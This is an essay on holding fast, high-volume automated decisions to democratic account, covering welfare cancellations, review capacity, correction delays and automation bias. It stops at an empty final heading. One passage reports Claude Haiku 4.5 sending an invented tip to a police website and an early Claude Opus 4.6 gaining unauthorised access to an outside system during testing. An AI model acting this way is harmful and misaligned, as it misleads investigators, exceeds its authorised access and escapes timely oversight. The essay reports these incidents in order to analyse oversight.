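# Democratic accountability for automated decisions made faster than humans can review them

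## What democratic accountability requires of an automated decision

Democratic accountability is the duty of those who hold power to explain their conduct to a body answerable to citizens, which can judge that conduct and impose consequences for it. A minister who answers questions in parliament has this duty, and so, less directly, does a bank that answers to a regulator. The institutions that enforce it took shape when people made official decisions one at a time. Computer systems now stop welfare payments, refuse insurance claims, remove posts and trade shares, often without anyone looking at the particular case, and can act faster than officials, courts or legislatures can follow. Whether democracies can still correct such decisions depends partly on how much their institutions ever needed to see. No parliament has read every benefit file, but to hold anyone to account, a parliament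 must be able to act on the reports it receives.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Much of the recent writing on accountable AI builds on a definition that Mark Bovens set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thought the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

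Accountability usually proceeds in stages. The actor supplies information about what it did, with reasons if something went wrong. The forum examines whether the information is adequate and the conduct defensible, then reaches a verdict. Yannis Papadopoulos, in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance* (2023), adds that the stages can vary independently, so a detailed report can lead to no debate and a long debate to no sanction.

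Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some require only reporting and debate. Bovens agrees with those who also require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only passing on information. But he defines consequences broadly to include fines, vetoes, resignations and ruined reputations, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but parliament can press the minister to make the agency follow it.

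According to Bovens, accountability is meant to support popular control, prevent abuse, and help agencies learn, because agencies that expect questions about their errors have a reason to fix them. Learning matters more when a computer is involved, because it will repeat a wrong decision until someone changes the program.

### One benefit claim, followed up the chain

Bovens describes representative democracy as a chain of delegation. Voters hand power to representatives, who hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of it to civil servants and agencies. Those who receive power account for its use to those who delegated it. Everyone in the middle is therefore both an actor, who gives an account, and a forum, which receives one. A minister, for example, questions the agency and then faces questions in parliament. An automated system adds a link at the bottom of the chain, below the official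 who used to decide.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated such a chain in Australia in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The framework, which dates from 2018, requires job seekers to complete set activities in return for income support. Agencies can suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. Services Australia and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations run the framework. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that a human decision-maker had to consider a person's circumstances first. Nobody updated the "predominantly automated" system to match, as iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system cancelled the payments of 964 people, according to AAP's *welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

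Suppose that one of the 964 had missed an interview because of illness. She needs to know that her payment has stopped, under which rule, and that no official considered her illness. She also needs to reach someone who can restore the money. An official at Services Australia needs the facts of her case and a chance to block the cancellation before it takes effect. The heads of the two agencies need to know whether the program still matches the statute and how many people it has affected, but they don't need her file. They must also be able to rewrite the program or switch it off. The minister and parliament need to know whether the agencies carried out the 2022 amendment. Parliament can change the law, withhold money or make the minister's position untenable. Voters need the least detail and have the least precise means of responding, since an election decides many other matters at the same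 time.

The claimant sees only her own case, and parliament learns of a wider pattern only if somebody further down reports it. In Australia, department staff briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024 about cancellations that might be unlawful. The Australian Council of Social Service raised its own concerns nine days later, and in February 2025 the department's secretary, its most senior official, made a statement to a Senate committee. In the *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), the department accepted every recommendation. All of Bovens's stages eventually took place, but the forums learned of the problem largely because the department told them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which grades arrangements by Bovens's conditions, rates accountability as "strained" when information depends on self-reporting, and that grade seems fair here.

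Accountability is also weak when the people who can question an agency cannot impose consequences. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) protested the department's announcement that cancellation powers it had paused would return on 26 October 2026. The Centre and the welfare groups that joined it sit on the department's reference group for the framework. They could ask questions, many of which they say went unanswered, but they could not stop the decision. Bovens had similarly observed that public panels often have no means of judging or sanctioning the agency that consults them.

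### Transparency, responsibility, liability and control

People often use "accountability" to mean related ideas, most commonly transparency, but an institution can have any of these without being accountable. Bovens treats open information as a precondition for accountability but not enough for it, because no particular forum has to examine the information. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports a finer division by the political scientist Jonathan Fox. An institution that only gives access to existing records offers "opaque" transparency. If outsiders can also demand explanations, the institution has soft accountability, which becomes hard only when someone can punish or compensate. With software agents, even perfect visibility may be useless. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that someone can watch everything an anonymous agent does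 and still have no defendant, because a legal remedy requires proof linking the action to the agent and the agent to the person or company behind it.

Transparency also carries a risk that its advocates tend to overlook. To use AI in rule-bound administration, states surround the model with thresholds, exception rules, written reasons and review records. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that a later government inherits all of these and can learn from them what passes review and what attracts scrutiny. This argument about incentives is theoretical, but it is a reason to want a forum that asks its own questions as well as collecting the paperwork.

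Responsibility concerns who had a task or who caused an outcome, and it can exist without a forum. In an example that Cranefield and Oren borrow from the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, a passenger who doesn't take the empty bus seat between two strangers may be responsible for their marriage, but nobody will ever ask the passenger to justify it. With software, responsibility and accountability routinely fall on different people. The programmer who coded a rule wrongly may have caused the error, while the head of the department, who has never seen the code, answers for it in parliament. Bovens calls the difficulty of tracing who did what "the problem of many hands". Courts commonly avoid it by treating the whole organisation as the actor, and parliaments by making the person at the top answer for everyone below.

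Legal liability is narrower than democratic accountability. It imposes a sanction for breaking a legal rule, whereas a parliament can call a minister to account for a policy that was lawful but foolish. A company might also pay damages without explaining what its system did.

Control is wider than accountability. Orders, budgets and statutes all direct conduct without anyone having to explain anything. An engineer can likewise use a kill switch, which shuts a system off entirely, without telling anyone why. The reverse failure is explanation without control, as when a committee gets a frank explanation from an agency that cannot change its supplier's program.

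### What makes a decision automated

An automated decision is a choice affecting people or markets that a computer system makes, or settles in practice, without a person weighing the case. Josh Kroll, in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, describes automation as moving a task from a person to a machine, which requires somebody to fix a rule in advance. When a bank replaces a loan officer's judgment with a credit score and a cutoff, the authority to lend moves from the officer who knew the customer to the department that set the cutoff. Kroll therefore calls "the computer decided" a fallacy. This also applies to machine learning, where the rule comes from patterns in data, because people still chose to use the rule and what to use it for.

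Legal definitions of automated decisions depend on how much a human took part. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in principle prohibits certain fully automated decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks its main rule into four conditions: (i) there is a decision, (ii) which is based solely (iii) on automated data processing, and (iv) which has legal or similarly significant effects for the person. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a decision about a state pension as an example of one with legal effects.

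An organisation could escape a prohibition on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the computer proposes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) calls such a role merely formal, not real oversight. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is instead whether there was "no meaningful human involvement", and a government minister can define what is meaningful. Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) expect this to encourage token involvement. The Act also confines the prohibition to decisions that use special categories of personal data. Canada's directive for federal institutions, described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact. If that human lacks the time, information or authority to disagree, the decision is still automated in substance. A trade that an algorithm places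 on an exchange is also automated in substance, but data protection rules don't cover it because it concerns no identifiable individual.

### Control before, during and after the fact

People can control an automated decision before, during or after the fact. Before a system acts, they can give approval, as when parliament passes the rule, the agency tests the program against it, or, in Canada, an official signs off each serious case. While the system is running, they can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reserves the term "human overseer" for someone outside the decision itself who is trained and placed to monitor operations and step in. After the system has acted, they can make corrections, which for the Australian job seeker means getting her payment back and getting the program repaired.

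Accountability in Bovens's sense comes mostly after a decision, because an actor explains what it has already done. It also affects decisions beforehand, since officials who expect hard questions adjust their plans. Cranefield and Oren apply this to software agents, which would choose courses of action that leave a log and decide as they work what information to keep. If the system saved nothing about why it cancelled a payment, the forum has no record of its reasons to examine six months later.

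Speed affects some of these controls more than others. Nobody can approve or interrupt a decision that is over before a person could read it. People can still examine it afterwards, although wrong decisions may accumulate in the meantime. Papadopoulos also notes that forums need time and expertise to examine decisions.

### Why private decisions come under democratic control

Papadopoulos says a political forum may demand an account either because it delegated the power in question or because the decision affects it. Voters never delegated to an insurer the power to refuse a claim, or to a fund the power to sell shares, and neither ground makes an insurer answerable to the electorate for each refusal. Democracies instead regulate these firms. The legislature writes the rules for insurance or trading, a regulator acts as the forum for the firms, and the regulator answers to a minister or to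 parliament. Bovens calls this kind of two-step relation "diagonal" accountability. He had auditors and inspectors of public bodies in mind, but the structure carries over to firms. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) lists regulators and AI companies among the pairs of forum and actor, and mentions the British data protection regulator's fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. Regulation works this way only if the regulator can understand what the firm's system is doing.

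Some technologists would rely on customers instead. Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, whose book Kun criticises, want developers to release AI without asking permission and improve it in response to feedback. Kun compares this to a medieval king telling his barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. The comparison is unkind but mostly right. Customers can stop using a bad coffee machine, but leaving does little for a patient whose insurer has already refused an operation, and people hurt by a market crash may never have been customers of the firm that set it off.

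A public body that uses private software may be unable to explain decisions for which it is answerable. The Houston school district used a company's secret algorithm to rate teachers and to decide on dismissals and merit pay. Kun recounts that neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm produced the ratings. The district stopped using it after the teachers won in court.

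### Whether an AI system can answer for itself

In Kun's definition, a forum questions a responsible party about the AI, rather than questioning the AI itself. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) explain why in *No One to Blame*. Being answerable is a status, like being a company director, that institutions give to those they expect to justify their conduct and face consequences. An AI system cannot go to prison, feel remorse or be sued. The researchers used 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions under which there is nobody to hold accountable, and they found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library, who had rejected its code. For over a week, no one could identify the person running the agent.

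Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful about what a machine can contribute. In their hypothetical earthquake rescue, a human operator asks a delivery robot why it was late. The robot had met an obstacle that was not on its map, and it explains that its rules allowed it to request a new aerial survey only if the map was at least a day old. The operator lowers that minimum age to one hour. The robot has informed the forum, answered questions and been corrected, without anyone having to assume that it could suffer a penalty.

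The two positions are compatible. A machine can supply much of an account, but a person or an organisation has to owe it. Nguyen and colleagues say that no amount of effort achieves accountability under their conditions, but they mean while the arrangement stays as it is, and legislatures can change it. In a welfare agency, the law already names who must answer, so the more worrying of their conditions is "nominal responsibility", where the person with formal responsibility has no authority to intervene. An official has only nominal responsibility if their name appears on a cancellation but their software gives them no way to refuse it.

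## How decisions outrun review: speed, volume and delay

An official whose software gives them no way to refuse a cancellation lacks authority, and a legislature could fix that by requiring a button for refusing. Speed raises a harder worry, that the official could not keep up even with the button. People who write about this often treat three difficulties as one: a decision may be over too quickly for anyone to interrupt, decisions may be too numerous for people to examine, or a decision may be too obscure to judge however long the reviewer has.

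Speed and obscurity are separate obstacles to review. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second, too fast for anyone to interrupt, but what they do is well understood. The algorithm that rated Houston's teachers was obscure even to the school district, although the district had time to look at each case before dismissing a teacher. More reviewers would help with a large volume of decisions, but they would not have made Houston's algorithm easier to understand.

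Speed, volume and delay hardly explain the unlawful cancellations in Australia, which were caused by an outdated program. There were 964 over about 27 months, or slightly more than one a day. One official spending ten minutes on each could have reviewed them all in about four weeks of work.

### What changes when decisions get faster

Speed itself has several aspects. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, distinguishes four: duration, timing, frequency and lived time.

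Duration is how long a decision takes. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, turns a long questionnaire into a risk score instantly. But the conduct that a computer evaluates may take time to unfold. Susser imagines a tweet in which someone threatens to kill another user. Later posts show that the two are friends and that one had just lured the other to a surprise party. Language models now detect tone far better than the filters Susser described in 2022, but a model that evaluates the tweet immediately still lacks the context that later posts provide.

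Timing refers to when the system steps in. Prevention used to rely mostly on fixed barriers such as locks, but fast software can judge a particular act and stop it immediately. A platform can block a post after the user clicks "post" but before it appears on other people's screens. Susser draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's worry about "perfect enforcement". Rules are often badly drafted, and a system that enforces them without exception also enforces their mistakes. A government's power is limited partly because it cannot catch everyone. Prevention also leaves a forum with less to examine, because nobody else saw the blocked post.

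Frequency is how often the system evaluates someone. Checking an ankle monitor's location more often only makes the monitoring more precise. Credit scores are different because they are supposed to sum up years of a person's conduct. They used to change about once a month, but credit bureaus now adjust them constantly. Susser thinks this turns an overall assessment into a series of tripwires and gives borrowers less time to notice a problem and make up for it.

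Lived time is time as the people being judged experience it. Susser admits to speculating here, but part of the argument is fairly certain. People need time to understand a decision before they can contest it, and they may refuse to accept decisions that arrive too fast and too often to follow.

Susser then describes four effects. "Disruption" means that automation replaces an existing norm about pace. The US Constitution guarantees criminal defendants a speedy trial, while the Senate's procedures slow lawmaking on purpose, so faster software may be welcome in a court and unwelcome in a legislature. "Re-calibration" shifts the balance between competing values. Citing Virginia Eubanks, Susser reports that when Indiana automated its welfare enrolment, the contract included a measure of how fast the call centres responded but not of whether they decided eligibility correctly.

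Displacement is the shifting of work from one part of a process to another. Social media companies saved time by removing posts automatically, then had to build slow appeal procedures when users objected to the errors. Anyone who looks only at the first stage will overestimate the time saved.

"Temporal fairness" concerns who gets fast treatment and who gets slow. Facebook ran a programme called XCheck that sent the posts of politicians and celebrities to better-trained staff before deciding whether to remove them, while ordinary users got a faster, rougher system. This suggests that volume alone does not rule out careful review, since Facebook was able to review some posts carefully and chose which users would benefit. Some lenders install devices, mainly in the cars of people with poor credit, that disable the car remotely as soon as the borrower misses a payment.

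### The accountability lag

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the lag in economic terms, as the growing gap between how fast AI multiplies actions that matter and how fast institutions become able to govern them. The security writer Bruce Schneier credits AI with four advantages: speed, scale, scope (it works in more domains) and sophistication (it takes in more factors at once). Oversight does not automatically gain any of these, because it depends on people's attention, expertise and authority. One more AI output costs very little, but a disputed diagnosis or refused benefit may require someone to investigate the individual case. In scientific publishing, AI makes convincing fake studies cheap to produce, and journals still have to find people to review them.

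AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, add a problem of timing. Organisations usually assign responsibility at identifiable points, such as a signature. An agent can combine several of these points into one continuous process, so a person sees the result only when it is too late to intervene.

The Stanford Law School essay borrows the idea of elasticity from economics. Accountability elasticity is the degree to which an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and make corrections grows as its system grows. If an agency goes from 10,000 automated decisions a day to one million (a rise of 9,900%) and doubles its review staff (a rise of 100%), its elasticity for review is about 0.01. The essay itself gives no formula and instead suggests asking which accountability mechanisms would grow if use of the system increased a hundredfold. "Governance debt" is activity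 that an organisation produces faster than it can answer for.

A single figure for elasticity would hide large differences between kinds of oversight, though. A kill switch can stop a million decisions as easily as ten thousand. Repairs also scale well, because the decisions come from the same program. Once a court or an engineer finds that a rule is wrong, one change can correct every later decision, although someone still has to undo the earlier ones. Explanations and appeals scale badly when the answer depends on a person's own circumstances, like the illness of the job seeker who missed her interview.

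So the essay is convincing about individual cases but less so about faults in a general rule. It also includes no measurements of lag. An agency with spare reviewers, or one whose system made fewer errors as it grew, could expand for some time without its reviews falling behind.

### How many reviewers a million decisions need

If a system makes one million decisions a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 166,700 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 20,800 people. Company doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied in batches, according to Stanford Law School. At that speed, about 42 people could review the million decisions in a day. With either number of reviewers, an organisation could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every decision.

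A staff of 20,800 is large but not absurd, since some governments and banks employ more people than that. At $30 an hour, the reviews would cost $5 million a day, or $5 per decision. Higher volume raises the total cost but not the cost per decision, so whether full review is too expensive depends on what is at stake in each decision. Five dollars is far too much for checking whether an email is spam but very little for checking the refusal of an operation.

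If the organisation hires too few people, cases pile up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way to review AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, gives the standard formula:

$$Q_{t+1} = \max(0,\ Q_t + A_t - K)$$

Here Q is the backlog, A is the review time new cases need, and K is the review time available. Tomorrow's backlog is today's plus new work minus what the staff can clear, and it cannot fall below zero. Little's law, a basic result about queues, implies that the average wait here is the backlog divided by the number of cases the staff clear each day.

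With 10,000 reviewers, the organisation in the example clears 480,000 cases a day and falls behind by 520,000. After 250 working days the backlog is 130 million cases, and a new case waits about 270 working days, which is more than a year. With 20,000 reviewers it falls behind by only 40,000 a day, and a new case waits about ten working days after the same period. That might be tolerable, but the delay keeps growing for as long as the shortfall lasts. A temporary rush does less damage because the backlog it creates is limited. If new cases never exceed what reviewers can clear by more than a fixed total over any stretch of days, the backlog never rises above its starting level by more than that total.

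The design in *Flow-by-Flow* limits how much work reviewers receive so that they have time to review each case properly, but it does not shorten the queue if too many cases enter it. A manager who cannot hire and does not want a queue can instead allow less than ten minutes for each review.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the likely result of AI agents outpacing their human supervisors "oversight saturation". Reviewers begin to trust the output by default, approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills the job requires. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. A short queue is therefore weak evidence of good review, because reviewers may have cleared it without reading the cases.

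Most organisations fully review only the decisions that someone disputes. If one person in a hundred appeals and each appeal takes an hour, a million decisions a day produce 10,000 hours of work, enough to occupy 1,250 reviewers working eight-hour days. If a cheaper, less accurate system raises appeals to five in a hundred, the number of reviewers needed rises to 6,250, which illustrates the displacement Susser describes. The calculation leaves out people who have good grounds to appeal but never do.

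### How many wrong decisions come before the stop

An organisation that cannot catch the first wrong decision can still limit how many follow it. The correction time is the time from the first wrong decision until the system stops making such decisions. It has three parts: the delay in detecting the fault, the delay in deciding what to do, and the delay in stopping. If the system makes wrong decisions at a steady rate, then:

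wrong decisions = wrong decisions per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to stop)

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and one in a thousand is wrong, which is 1,000 wrong decisions a day. If it takes 30 days to detect the fault, ten to decide to stop the system and five to stop it, the system makes 45,000 wrong decisions. An instant kill switch would prevent 5,000 of them, while halving the detection time would prevent 15,000. This calculation has a weakness, because it treats every wrong decision as equally serious, and one wrongly refused operation can matter more than a thousand late payments.

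Detection can take a long time even at a company that keeps detailed records. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reprints the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying things, logging in to accounts, giving personal details or sending anything that could do damage, but they contained no general ban on filling in and sending forms.

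Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, found it marked as spam in the website's records, so it had never reached homicide investigators. They still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

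That judgment seems right for this tip, but mainly because there was only one. At ten tips a day, the model would have sent about 810 by the time Anthropic told the police. The police would probably have noticed that many themselves, which the formula doesn't account for. People tend to notice errors that arrive in large numbers, but infrequent errors spread among people who don't know one another can last for years, as the Australian cancellations did. In both the Australian case and this one, the public body or parliament concerned learned of the fault largely because those who ran the system reported it.

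Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an even longer delay. In January 2026, an early version of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic later had an AI agent scan about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. The scan found three but missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models.

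The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts by machine and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 190,000 working days to read the flagged ones alone, so only a machine could have done the job. The earlier search had failed because it never reached the right records, not because of reading speed.

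### When speed is harmless and when delay is worse

Susser says speed is not always bad, and few people object to some very fast systems. A driver who had to approve each action of the anti-lock brakes would crash, but people do most of the controlling before the brakes act. Engineers can test them on ice before anyone buys the car, and nobody disputes what brakes are for. If the design has a fault, the manufacturer can recall the cars.

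Spam filters make huge numbers of decisions that no one reviews. Few people mind, because losing a newsletter does little harm and the recipient can look in the junk folder. But a filter can sort far more important messages just as quickly. Philadelphia officials did not explain how the false tip was marked as spam. If a filter did it, as seems likely, it helped the police. If the same filter had discarded a message from a real witness, it could have done serious harm, and quite possibly nobody would have found out.

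A bank has to decide at once whether to block a suspicious card payment, because stolen money is hard to recover. Let q be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, F the loss from a fraud, and B the cost of inconveniencing an honest customer. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of qF, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q)B. If F is $500 and B is $20, the bank should block any payment with more than about a 4% chance of being fraudulent. A system that follows this rule will stop many honest customers, most of whom can resolve the problem with a phone call.

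Someone still has to set B, the value placed on the trouble a blocked payment causes an honest customer. If the bank pays for fraud while the customer bears the embarrassment at the till, the bank has a reason to set B too low. A regulator can challenge that figure without reviewing any blocked payments.

Missile interception is the clearest case of delay being worse, because approval is useless once the missile has landed. It is also much more dangerous than blocking a card, because if the system mistakes an airliner for a missile, an appeal cannot undo the passengers' deaths. Commanders can decide beforehand where to switch the system on and what it may fire at, and an inquiry can examine those choices later, but neither gives anyone control over each shot.

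Delay can also do harm in an ordinary office. A family waiting for its first benefit payment would gain from a system that approved the claim in seconds, and would lose little without a human reviewer. Human review matters more when a claim is refused, so an agency could automate its approvals and keep its staff for the refusals. This would reduce the number of cases that need review, but the agency would have to accept some mistaken payments.

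### The argument that fast decisions escape accountability

Anti-lock brakes and card blocks are easy cases because people can either test the system thoroughly beforehand or undo its mistakes cheaply. The sceptical argument concerns decisions where neither is true. In its strongest form it has seven premises:

1. Accountability needs a forum that can find out about wrong decisions, judge them and have them corrected in time.
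2. People cannot review each decision when the decisions are fast or numerous enough.
3. Samples, records and machines that monitor other machines do not replace that review.
4. Nobody can slow or stop the systems at an acceptable cost.
5. Supervisors cannot understand what the systems devise.
6. Remedies come too late or repair too little.
7. The control that legislatures and courts have over general rules does not make up for all this.

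Therefore, beyond some speed and scale, automated decisions escape democratic accountability.

The argument works by elimination, so someone who accepts the arithmetic behind premise 2 can still reject the conclusion by showing that one of the other routes works, for example that samples catch the errors soon enough or that compensation fully makes up for the harm. Premise 5 has a different role, because understanding a system doesn't correct anything by itself. Without that understanding, though, an inspector may not recognise a bad decision in a sample, and a legislature may not know what rule to write. The conclusion follows only for a system whose decisions satisfy all seven premises. It is not enough that premise 4 is plausible for missile defence and premise 5 for an exotic financial product.

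## Human review of single decisions

The second premise of the sceptical argument is that people cannot review each decision when decisions are fast or numerous enough. Reviewing a million decisions a day for ten minutes each would be expensive but possible. It would be worth paying for only if reviewers usually notice when a computer's proposal is wrong, and most laws on automated decisions assume that they do.

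### Approving, watching and answering complaints

Laws and companies use the term "human oversight" for three different jobs. An approver must agree before each decision takes effect. A monitor watches a running system, lets most decisions pass, and may step in. A complaints reviewer looks at a decision only after someone has objected to it.

An approver has to keep pace with the system. A monitor has to notice a rare fault after hours without one, and react before it does harm. A complaints reviewer has far fewer cases and often learns information the computer did not have, such as the job seeker's illness, but never sees the cases of people who didn't complain.

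### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits significant decisions made by a computer alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Humans can therefore have two roles. They can approve decisions, which can take those decisions outside the prohibition, or review complaints, which the law requires under these two exceptions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's public technology office, describes a similar double role in British law and adds that review must be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

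In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to escape the prohibition through token approval. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it supplied only a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have been unable to explain the score to her, and the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA, which could explain it, to do so.

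The judgment leaves some doubt about how much reliance on a score is too much. It probably covers a lender whose staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but probably not one whose staff often lend to such people.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns the monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess credit, job applications or claims for public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers do not have to approve each decision, although two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification.

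No regulator can enforce these duties yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in June the member states gave final approval to an amendment postponing them (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They are now due to begin in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

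Article 22 itself is unchanged, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights group EDRi objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise text in which member states' negotiators restored the prohibition but loosened the exception for contracts. Under that text, an automated decision could count as "necessary" even if a human could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then automate its refusals more easily. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. According to Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks on a final text have to wait until the European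 Parliament settles its own position.

Britain has already made a larger change by replacing Article 22 in British law through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the data protection regulator summarises this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Where no sensitive data is involved, an organisation can generally let a computer decide alone if it tells the person about the decision, hears their objections, and provides a human reviewer on request. In effect, Britain now relies on complaints reviewers instead of approvers for most decisions. This is more defensible than it sounds, given how badly approvers perform, but it does much less for people who never learn that they could complain.

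The Act sets a far weaker test for the intelligence services than the "meaningful" human involvement it requires elsewhere. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer could have intervened in ten thousand decisions but never did, none of them would count as entirely automated. Ministers need Parliament's approval for any regulation that defines "meaningful", which at least gives a democratic body a vote on how much review is enough.

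### Ben Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green compared the policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because an official will supposedly catch the faults.

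Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public could then examine and reject the plan. This would be slow, and agencies would find good evidence hard to produce, but it is reasonable to test a safeguard before relying on it.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

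Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time, and the most experienced 46%.

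Training does not reliably stop people from following a machine's bad advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 24 percentage points. The sample was small, and the doctors were not treating real patients.

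*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 participants, of whom 1,345 were civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not defer more to the algorithm. This counts against the idea that computers have a special authority over officials. It does not show that human review catches mistakes, because a reviewer who follows bad advice from a computer as often as from a colleague still lets errors through.

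Reviewers may become worse at catching errors as they get used to a system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, the people who relied on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. A trial in the first week could therefore overstate how well reviewers will perform after six months.

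Explanations reduce over-reliance on a computer's recommendations only under certain conditions, according to a Stanford analysis cited by Spatola. They help mainly when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check it. A benefits officer with a daily target may have no such reason, because disagreeing with the computer takes longer than agreeing and may require a justification to a supervisor.

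Polish job centres seem to have had this problem. From 2014 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That low rate proves little by itself, because clerks would also rarely need to correct a very accurate program. But the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks had little time to think about the result and feared trouble with their superiors.

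The experiments support the claim that people who see the computer's answer first are bad at noticing when it is wrong, and that experience helps only partly. They do not show that people are incapable of review. Few experiments reproduce the conditions of a real office. In one respect they probably overestimate how well reviewers perform, because researchers plant many errors, whereas an official may see hundreds of sound proposals before a bad one.

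### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

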